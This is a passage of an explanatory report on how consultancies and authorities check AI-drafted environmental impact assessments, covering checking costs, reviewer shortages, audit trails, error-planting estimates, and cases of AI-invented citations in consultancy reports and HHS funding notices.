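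Even a draft with no errors would take 22 hours, because the ecologist would still have to check it to know that it had none. Halving the time per check would save 10 hours, as much as eliminating every error. A consultancy can make checks faster by having the tool cite the page or recording behind each claim. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a worker who checks AI drafts. As long as the drafts still need checking, easier checking lets fewer errors through, while a more accurate AI only makes the work faster.

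Checking one claim in ten cuts the total to 5 hours but leaves about 18 errors in the chapter. If the sample contains any error, the team should check the other 180 claims, so the work will usually take longer than 5 hours.

Lijo, an independent researcher, suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. The thin check takes 27 hours less than the full one and lets through 18 more errors, so it saves 1.5 hours per extra error. It saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 1.5 hours to deal with later. A misspelt place name takes less, but a wrong colony count that sends people back to the collision estimate probably takes more, and a missed roost can mean losing a whole survey season.

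The consultancy pays for checking, but the authority, the residents and the bats bear most of the harm from errors. If its fixed fee is based on 40 hours, the consultancy keeps 35 hours' worth of the money after a thin check and 8 hours' worth after a full one. A rival that plans to check one claim in ten can also bid lower, and a proponent comparing two well-written chapters may not see the difference. Respondents to Bond and Dusík's survey expected AI to disrupt fee structures such as day rates. Bond and Dusík also report a concern that clients or regulators will demand faster work at the expense of quality.

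### Measured savings

The timed work most similar to writing and checking an assessment chapter was done in Germany. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, timed a sworn expert who writes reports on damaged medical devices for courts, insurers and public authorities. The expert wrote three reports with an AI drafting tool and three without. With the tool, writing time fell by half and document research time by a third, but final review took twice as long. Overall, the tool saved 30% of the expert's time.

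Those percentages are consistent only if final review took no more than about 13% of the measured time before the tool was introduced. If review had taken a third of the time, doubling it would have cancelled out the saving from halving everything else. The timings also exclude site inspections and telephone calls, so the percentage saved on the whole job was smaller. Six reports by one expert are weak evidence, and Sigloch and Benzmüller do not report how many errors remained in the finished reports.

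*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, covers far more occupations and includes a public set of 220 tasks. According to Lijo, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to assess a finished version, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

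Lijo calculated the range of possible speedups for the whole process, treating the 109 minutes as the time an expert needs to review a draft. Experts preferred GPT-5's version to a human's 39% of the time. If an expert had to redo all the others from scratch, using GPT-5 would make the work only 1.12 times as fast. If every draft needed at most a trivial fix, the work would be about 3.6 times as fast. Newer models should do better within that range. But even an instant and perfect model could not make the work more than 3.7 times as fast while an expert spends 109 minutes on every draft.

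People can go faster than this by checking less, but timesheets alone won't show any loss of accuracy. Lijo cites an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26 minutes, about 30% less, but were right 60% of the time.

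Workers' own estimates are weaker evidence. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a 2026 survey in which AI users reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending more than six on checking outputs, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, the net saving is less than five hours. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a trial of early-2025 tools that Lijo reanalysed, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, and their estimates of the speed-up were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

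#### Sorting research papers

Savings are larger when a task is mostly sorting and wrongly including an item adds only a little reading. In *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*, Nykvist, Macura and colleagues (2025) used a completed review of demand for electric-vehicle charging, for which one person had already screened nearly 12,000 titles and abstracts. They had three GPT models from 2023 score 11,984 records for relevance from 0 to 1, tried different cut-off scores, and compared the results with the papers kept in the final review.

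The oldest model could have ruled out 1,100 records without losing a relevant paper, and the newest could have ruled out about 6,700, or more than half. If the reviewers had accepted losing up to 5% of the relevant papers, the newest model would have saved them 75% of the reading. The loss an assessment can accept depends on what the papers are for. Losing one of many similar studies of bat collisions may do little harm, but losing the only study of the species in the barn could change the conclusion.

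Nykvist and colleagues could identify the best cut-off only because people had already read everything. A team starting a new review would have to read some of the rejected papers to find out where to set it, which would reduce the saving. The test also covered only one review and counted records rather than hours.

Fast screening can also leave more for people to read. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a medical review, GPT-4o took about 3.5 seconds to screen an article, but it judged 52 full reports eligible, while the human reviewers kept 18.

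#### The cost of building a tool

A team that builds its own tool also has to recover the time spent building it. Cilliers and colleagues stopped refining their screening tool when they felt that developing and verifying it would take more time than screening manually many times over several years. They did not measure this. For example, if a tool takes 200 hours to build and test and saves two hours per project, it has to screen 100 projects to break even. Changes in the law can add to the development time. Cilliers and colleagues expected any change to the listing notices to require a complete revision of their instructions.

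### Shortages of reviewers

Errors that a consultancy leaves in a report become the competent authority's problem, and many authorities have too few people to find them.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Local Authority Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025* (2025) covers 148 of England's 327 planning departments, which responded in January and February 2025. Ecology and biodiversity was the most common skills gap, reported by 53% of departments, down from 70% in 2023. A department with a gap may still have an ecologist, but not enough capacity. Recruitment was difficult for 79% of departments, and 89% of those blamed a lack of applicants with the right skills. Training budgets averaged about £282 per employee, which would not pay for much training in checking an AI bat classifier.

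Other figures suggest that the shortage is an old one. *Survey of Local Authorities Highlights Lack of Capacity*, from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reports on an earlier survey of 337 people working for English planning authorities. Only 5% thought they had enough ecological staff to scrutinise every relevant application. CIEEM also reports that 56% of respondents in Scotland had less than one full-time ecologist for planning work.

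Staff shortages in planning departments as a whole may be getting worse while the departments' ecology capacity improves. The Home Builders Federation (2026) sent information requests to councils in England and Wales and found 90% of planning departments below full staffing in 2025/26, up from 80% a year earlier. The average council had fewer than 36 planning staff and needed about 44, according to Housing Today's *New NPPF puts already under-resourced planning teams under further stress*. The federation lobbies for faster decisions on housing, and the councils defined full staffing, so both had some reason to emphasise the shortage.

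The United States has lost reviewers much faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*, federal permitting roles have fallen by 20–30% since the start of 2025. Bravender (2026) reported in *Year-end data reveals extent of Trump’s agency purges* that official personnel data show a staff cut of about 16% across the main energy and environmental agencies in President Trump's first year back in office.

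The losses among ecologists appear to be heavier. The US Fish and Wildlife Service advises other agencies on endangered species. Its ecological services program has lost nearly 25% of its staff, a former head of the program's work told senators in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Fish and Wildlife Service Hobbled by Staff Cuts, Lawmakers Told*, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Lost 36% of Staff Since 2024* reports that staff across the whole service, including people who never review a project, fell from 9,957 to 6,333. There are 44% fewer environmental protection specialists in Montana, where these officials often prepare the documents behind permitting decisions (Deseret News, 2026).

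The former official now works for a conservation group and the center campaigns against the cuts, but the official data are consistent with their claims. In E&E News' *Federal exodus imperils Trump's permitting goals*, two federal officials said that reviews were still thorough. One of them, at the Department of Agriculture, also acknowledged "losing a lot of talent".

### How faster drafting can lengthen the queue

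AI can produce an analysis in moments, but checking it may mean reading the sources, repeating the calculation or consulting another expert. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that this takes time even when the analysis is sound, and that more capable models may produce more interconnected material to assess. An authority whose staff are already busy can therefore quickly fall behind with its checks.

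Suppose an authority has one ecologist, who takes a week on average to review a chapter. Chapters arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the ecologist's working time that reviews take up.

| Chapters arriving in 20 weeks | Share of the ecologist's time | Average wait before review |
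|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 week |
| 16 | 80% | 4 weeks |
| 18 | 90% | 9 weeks |
| 19 | 95% | 19 weeks |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

Adding two chapters to the existing 16 more than doubles the wait. Faster drafting could have this effect by bringing in more applications or by producing longer chapters that take more time to review.

Cursory checking creates more work because the authority has to return faulty chapters and review them again. If a quarter of the 16 chapters come back once, the ecologist has 20 reviews to do and never catches up. Some of Bond and Dusík's respondents also feared that people would use AI to generate statements meant to slow agencies down.

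Nobody has measured this effect in impact assessment. The number of wind farms depends much more on land, finance and grid connections than on how fast a consultant can write, and bat surveys still take a season. Longer chapters and repeat reviews therefore seem more likely to cause delay than many new projects arriving at once.

### Ways to fund and speed up checking

Fees and contracts can pay for more hours of checking. Shared pools and AI tools are meant to help an authority's existing reviewers do more, while a longer deadline mainly gives them more time.

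#### Application fees

A fee makes the proponent pay for the review its project requires. In April 2025, England raised planning fees for householders and introduced fees for some minor applications. Home extensions seldom need an EIA, so for a project such as a wind farm, the government's plan to let councils set their own fees matters more than these changes.

More funding, however, cannot quickly increase the number of ecologists. In the English survey, 74% of departments called the lack of qualified people in the labour market a significant barrier. A council that depends on fees may also have to cut reviewers when applications fall, then struggle to replace them when applications recover. An extra charge for each repeat review would help by giving proponents a reason to pay for better checking before they submit.

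#### Shared pools of specialists

In England, 31% of planning departments share ecology and biodiversity skills with other councils. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports councils, has published a guide to the subject, *Making the most of scarce ecological expertise*. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a Permitting Corps of professionals from several disciplines who would work alongside whichever agency teams needed them.

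Pools can shorten queues even without new staff. If two authorities each have one ecologist who is busy 80% of the time, the average wait at each is four weeks. If they share both ecologists, the equivalent formula for two reviewers gives an average wait of less than two weeks, because one can take a chapter while the other is busy. But a pool doesn't help with a shortage that affects all its members at once, and an ecologist from the far end of the county may know less about the site.

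#### Checking budgets in contracts

A proponent can list the hours for checking separately in the consultancy's contract and forbid using them for anything else. For the bat chapter, the contract would list 20 hours for checks and 10 for corrections. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, recommends including checking in staff workloads so that it doesn't become unpaid work. It also recommends logging the time spent checking each item and the changes made, which would show if checking declined.

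Paying for 20 hours does not guarantee 20 hours of attention. A fixed budget may also be too small if the draft is worse than expected, so the contract should let the checker ask for more time or reject the draft. More seriously, a proponent who wants a cheap approval has little reason to include this clause unless the authority or a lender insists.

#### Longer deadlines

More time would help an authority get through a busy month or wait for a missing survey, but a bill in the United States would limit that time. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the Senate has passed and the House has yet to decide on, would set deadlines for nearly every stage of a NEPA review. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), staff shortages and limited budgets would not excuse a missed deadline. If a delay lasted too long, the bill would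 bar the head of a key permitting agency from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters.

There are serious arguments against longer deadlines. Bagley (2026) concludes in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* that federal permitting is already a substantial drag on American infrastructure, although the available studies do not support a reliable estimate of its size. Extra time also would not solve an ecologist's overload, because if chapters keep arriving faster than one person can review them, any deadline will eventually be too short.

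Philip Rossetti, an energy researcher quoted by Axios (2025), pointed out that a short-staffed agency can still issue permits quickly but will have to redo them if they fail in court. Bagley attributes most of the cost of permitting to the steps that agencies and developers take to protect themselves against lawsuits. Well-checked reports might reduce that cost by giving opponents fewer errors to attack, but nobody has tested this.

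#### AI help for reviewers

Agencies are already turning to AI to cope with faster reviews and fewer staff, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Bond and Dusík's respondents thought AI could help stretched authorities regain capacity and depend less on consultants. In the foreword to the English survey, the government's chief planner writes that modern software and data tools can cut processing times by more than 30%. That figure isn't specific to AI, and the foreword gives no source for it.

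Reviewers who use AI tools also need time to check the output. If a tool flags 60 possible faults in the bat chapter and each takes ten minutes to look into, the ecologist has spent 10 hours before starting on anything the tool missed. The tool may also miss the same things as the AI that wrote the chapter. Bond and Dusík's respondents also worried that the promise of AI would increase the pressure for faster reviews, in which case the ecologist would gain no time. An authority would do better to use the tool to sort comments and compare figures between chapters, and to spend the time saved on site visits and looking for omissions.

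## How to tell whether the checking was done

An authority with one overworked ecologist cannot repeat every check on the wind farm's bat chapter, so it has to judge whether the consultancy carried them out. But the chapter will read much the same whether a specialist spent 20 minutes or 20 hours checking it. Lenders, courts and residents have the same problem.

The best evidence is the audit trail, which may not come with the report. An authority can request it, and a lender can make it a condition of the loan. Residents in the UK and the EU have a legal right to environmental information that public authorities hold, but this right doesn't help them if the authority never asked the consultancy for the trail.

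### What the audit trail should hold

The trail needs one entry for each AI output. This invented entry covers part of the bat chapter.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| AI output | Draft text on bat activity, with 60 claims about the site and 25 references |
| Tool and version | DraftTool 3.2 |
| Date | 10 August 2026 |
| Inputs | Prompt 12, bat passes for 1 May to 29 July, and the roost survey, but not the equipment log |
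| Raw output | Unedited copy in the file bats_draft_01 |
| Checker | Anna Rees, bat ecologist, full member of CIEEM, nine years of surveys; did not write the prompt |
| What she checked and how | Listed the expected impacts before reading the draft; compared all 60 claims with the survey files; recalculated the averages from the detector files and equipment log |
| Errors found | Average should be 18 passes a night, not 14, because the detector was off for 20 nights; barn colony has 140 bats, not 40; nothing on lighting at the substation |
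| Changes made | Corrected all three; recalculated the collision estimate and revised the summary |
| Not checked | The 25 references, which went to a second ecologist |
| Time spent | 11.5 hours |
| Sign-off | A. Rees, 14 August 2026, for the 60 site claims only |

The list of inputs shows that the average was wrong because nobody gave the tool the equipment log. A reader who sees this can ask whether the missing log affected other outputs. If a firm leaves out the "not checked" row, as it may be tempted to do, people will assume that the signature covers everything.

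RICS also requires firms to record which AI systems could materially affect their work, and why. If the trail began with such a list, an official who knows that the consultancy uses a bat classifier could see at once if the classifier was missing from it.

Some consultancies will hesitate to record their errors because opponents could quote them. Authorities can reduce that worry by treating corrected errors as evidence that checking was done, which they usually are. The record can also be faked, since an LLM could write a convincing one in seconds. The simplest test is to pick an entry and repeat the check it describes. Here, that means opening the roost survey and looking for the figure of 140 bats.

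### Signs that a check was nominal

A checking record that lists no errors may be honest. If 3% of a draft's claims are wrong, a checker who examines 60 of them has about a 16% chance of finding nothing to correct. For 200 claims, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A clean record for one short section is little reason for suspicion, but clean records for a dozen AI-drafted chapters suggest that nobody checked them properly.

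The time spent is easier to judge. Suppose the tool produced a draft with 200 claims at 4:10 p.m. and the specialist signed it off at 4:55. That leaves 13.5 seconds per claim, too little time to open a source, let alone read it. Forty-five minutes would be reasonable for checking a sample of seven or eight claims, provided the trail records it as a sample.

A single signature covering bats, noise, peat and resettlement is another warning sign, because few people are competent in all four. A coordinator can properly sign for a whole report, as the REAP does in New South Wales, but each subject still needs a named specialist.

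The text itself may also show that it wasn't checked. *Beyond the hype* (Schramm, 2026), the NAEP slides mentioned earlier, includes a sample of poor AI writing that calls wetlands important four times in four sentences without naming one. A specialist who had visited the site and checked that paragraph would have added the name of a stream or deleted the paragraph.

A reference that doesn't exist is the strongest sign that the checking wasn't done, because nobody can have opened it. But a real source may also be hard to find, because the link is dead, the journal's name is wrong, or the source is an unpublished survey. In that case the reader should ask the consultancy for a copy, which a checker who opened the source should be able to send quickly.

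A checker should find the source itself, not just another paper that cites it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of these errors, so an invented bat study could appear in a genuine paper's reference list.

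A resident may have time to look up only 20 of a report's 400 references. If four of the 400 are invented, a random 20 will include at least one of them only about 19% of the time. A better place to start is the references behind the conclusions the proponent most needs, such as a low estimate of bat deaths.

### Planting errors to measure a checker's catch rate

The audit trail lists the errors a checker found, but not the ones they missed. A consultancy can estimate how many the checker missed by planting errors in a copy of a real draft. Someone other than the checker adds, say, ten false statements and keeps a list of them. Afterwards, that person counts how many the checker found and makes sure that none of the ten reaches the final report.

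Suppose the checker finds 8 of the 10 planted errors, along with 16 real ones. The catch rate for planted errors is 80%. If the 16 real errors are also 80% of the total, the draft had about 20 real errors, and about 4 remain. The general formula is

real errors left ≈ real errors found × (planted errors missed / planted errors found)

which here gives 16 × 2/8 = 4.

As with the test for candidates, ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, so the number of real errors left could be from none to about 20. If the checker found 40 of 50 planted errors and the same 16 real ones, the range would narrow to about 2 to 8.

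The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. They may not be, because changing a number is much easier than inventing a subtle misreading of a survey. If real errors are harder to find, more of them remain than the formula estimates.

| True catch rate for real errors | Real errors left after the checker finds 16 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 60% | 11 |
| 40% | 24 |

Omissions should be counted separately. If eight of ten planted errors are wrong figures and two are deletions, a checker who finds every wrong figure but neither deletion still scores 80%. A client who saw only that score would not know the checker had missed every omission. The consultancy should plant enough deletions to measure their catch rate separately.

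An authority that receives a finished report can use a related method without planting anything. It can have two reviewers list the report's errors separately, then compare the lists. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's errors, so they probably found about two-thirds of all the errors in the report. That puts the total at about 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so they probably missed about one. Reviewers often tend to miss the same errors, however, and when they do, this estimate is too low.

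Nobody seems to have published results from either method for assessment reports. An authority that asks a consultancy for its catch rate may be the first to do so, and should also ask how the consultancy chose the planted errors.

### Published documents with false sources

The best-documented failures of checking are not impact assessments. They concern consultancy reports on other subjects and a US health department's funding rules.

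In May 2025, the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report on health care staffing. The consultancy Deloitte produced it at a cost of nearly $1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist and used some of them in cost-effectiveness analyses (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Storyboard18's *Deloitte accused once more of using AI-generated citations in $1.6 million report* reports at least four non-existent references. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, as a co-author. She said the paper did not exist and she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

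Deloitte replied that it had used AI to support a small number of citations, that it was correcting them, and that the findings were unaffected. The last claim is hard to accept without more detail. A cost-effectiveness figure attributed to a non-existent paper needs another source, and a corrected footnote does not show whether Deloitte had that source when it wrote the report.

Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its $290,000 fee for a report on the welfare system. Paoli describes how a researcher noticed references to non-existent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the revised version, the firm disclosed that it had used an AI tool.

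KPMG, another large consultancy, withdrew a report in June 2026 that appeared to contain numerous hallucinations. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026), the firm had apparently used AI to source parts of the report, which was about the benefits of AI. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, also reports GPTZero's warning that invented citations are increasing. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that detects AI text, but Yin's much larger audit also suggests an increase.

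#### The US health department's citations

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued funding notices for its teen pregnancy prevention program. The notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Two local governments and two non-profits sued.

Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up seven articles that the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles did not support HHS's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

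Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* on 19 August 2026. He wrote that the studies HHS cited "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" they were cited for. He called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations but did not find that HHS had used AI. Crosscheck goes further than the judge did when it reports that he "found" the policy rested on citations that do not exist.

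The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from applying the policy until the court makes a final ruling. Judge Cooper declined to restore the grants HHS had already cancelled, because his court's power to do so was less clear.

#### Are there cases in impact assessment?

So far, there seems to be no publicly known case of a named assessment report with AI-invented sources. The science blog Southern Fried Science raised the possibility in 2026, but only as a "what if". Schramm writes in his slides that agencies are already receiving environmental reports with fabricated citations and incorrect references to regulations. But he gives no examples, so we can't tell how common this is.

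The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that assessment reports are free of such errors. In the Canadian, Australian and US cases, a journalist, a researcher and an opposing lawyer found the false sources. A wind farm's technical appendix probably has fewer readers of that kind. All these cases also involve invented sources, which outsiders can find much more easily than omissions.

### Who answers for an error that nobody caught

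The consultant answers first to the client, who may be able to recover money under the contract, as the Australian government did. The supplier of the AI tool is unlikely to be liable. Duck cites a 2024 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects, which found that software suppliers carry no legal liability for hallucinated output. NAEP's code of ethics, which Schramm quotes, also makes members personally responsible for the validity of data and analyses that they or people under their direction produce.

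The proponent bears the cost if an error delays the project or invalidates its approval. It may try to recover that cost from the consultancy, but its chances will depend on the contract and on whether it can prove the consultancy was careless. An audit trail would be important evidence for either side.

The authority answers for the decision, because opponents challenge its approval in court, not the consultant's chapter. In one Irish case, a developer submitted its own ecological report for a housing project, and the national planning board gave permission. A High Court challenge later halted the project, and the judge criticised the board for "laxity in scrutiny", according to The Ditch. The developer's ecologists did their work in February 2020, before LLMs were in common use, but an authority that accepts an AI-written chapter without scrutiny runs the same risk.

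Residents usually have no contract with the consultancy, so their main remedy is to challenge the approval. Whether they could claim compensation is less clear. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, described a "liability gap" where harm from an AI tool is hard to attribute to any one person. Duck gives the example of a planning officer who relies on an error in an AI-drafted appraisal of a development's finances. Existing law does not clearly identify who is at fault in that case.

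Duck also writes that practitioners keep "total professional exposure", which seems to contradict this. Both can be true if the exposure is mainly to clients and professional bodies, and the gap concerns everyone else. A specific sign-off should narrow the gap, because an ecologist who signed that she had compared all 60 claims with the survey files could not easily blame the tool for a wrong one.

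### How courts might treat the approval

Under settled law, US courts generally judge a challenge to a federal agency's environmental review by asking whether the agency's action was arbitrary or capricious, the same standard Judge Cooper applied to HHS. An agency can fail this test by ignoring an important aspect of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) explains that NEPA requires agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental effects but does not require any particular result. Amendments in 2023 also require professional integrity and reliable data.

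US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. In the HHS case, government lawyers offered more moderate readings of the policy at the hearing, and Judge Cooper rejected them because they came from the lawyers, not the agency. An agency that based its estimate of bat deaths on an invented study would therefore struggle to save its approval by producing a real study in court.

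But an error does not automatically overturn an approval. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference under NEPA, and said a flawed impact statement need not undo an approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project with a better one. In judicial review, courts in England and Wales must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. People there normally have six weeks to challenge a planning permission, so an error found a year later may never reach a court.

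Commentators can still only predict how courts will handle errors that come from AI. Saren, a doctoral candidate in law, thinks AI-assisted reviews may be especially vulnerable if nobody can trace their reasoning, and proposes that judges test an AI tool's technical reliability much as they test expert evidence. Duck considers it inevitable that a significant claim will arise from an AI-assisted planning submission that nobody properly verified.

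Former US officials have given a similar warning about AI in rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Agencies must give reasoned decisions, and it is generally impossible to understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is a serious problem if an agency simply adopts the AI's output, but much less serious if a specialist has checked the estimate of bat deaths against the surveys and the agency explains in its own words why it accepts the result. A judge can review that explanation even if AI wrote the first draft.

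The HHS ruling is the closest guide available, but it is preliminary and concerns funding rules. The false citations were only one of several faults. Judge Cooper found that some requirements were probably too vague to follow and that others went against the evidence, and the government offered little defence on these points. A court would probably be more forgiving of one invented reference in a bat chapter based on sound surveys. The approvals most at risk are those where the false source was the only support for an important conclusion, or where a missed legal trigger meant the project never had the assessment the law required.
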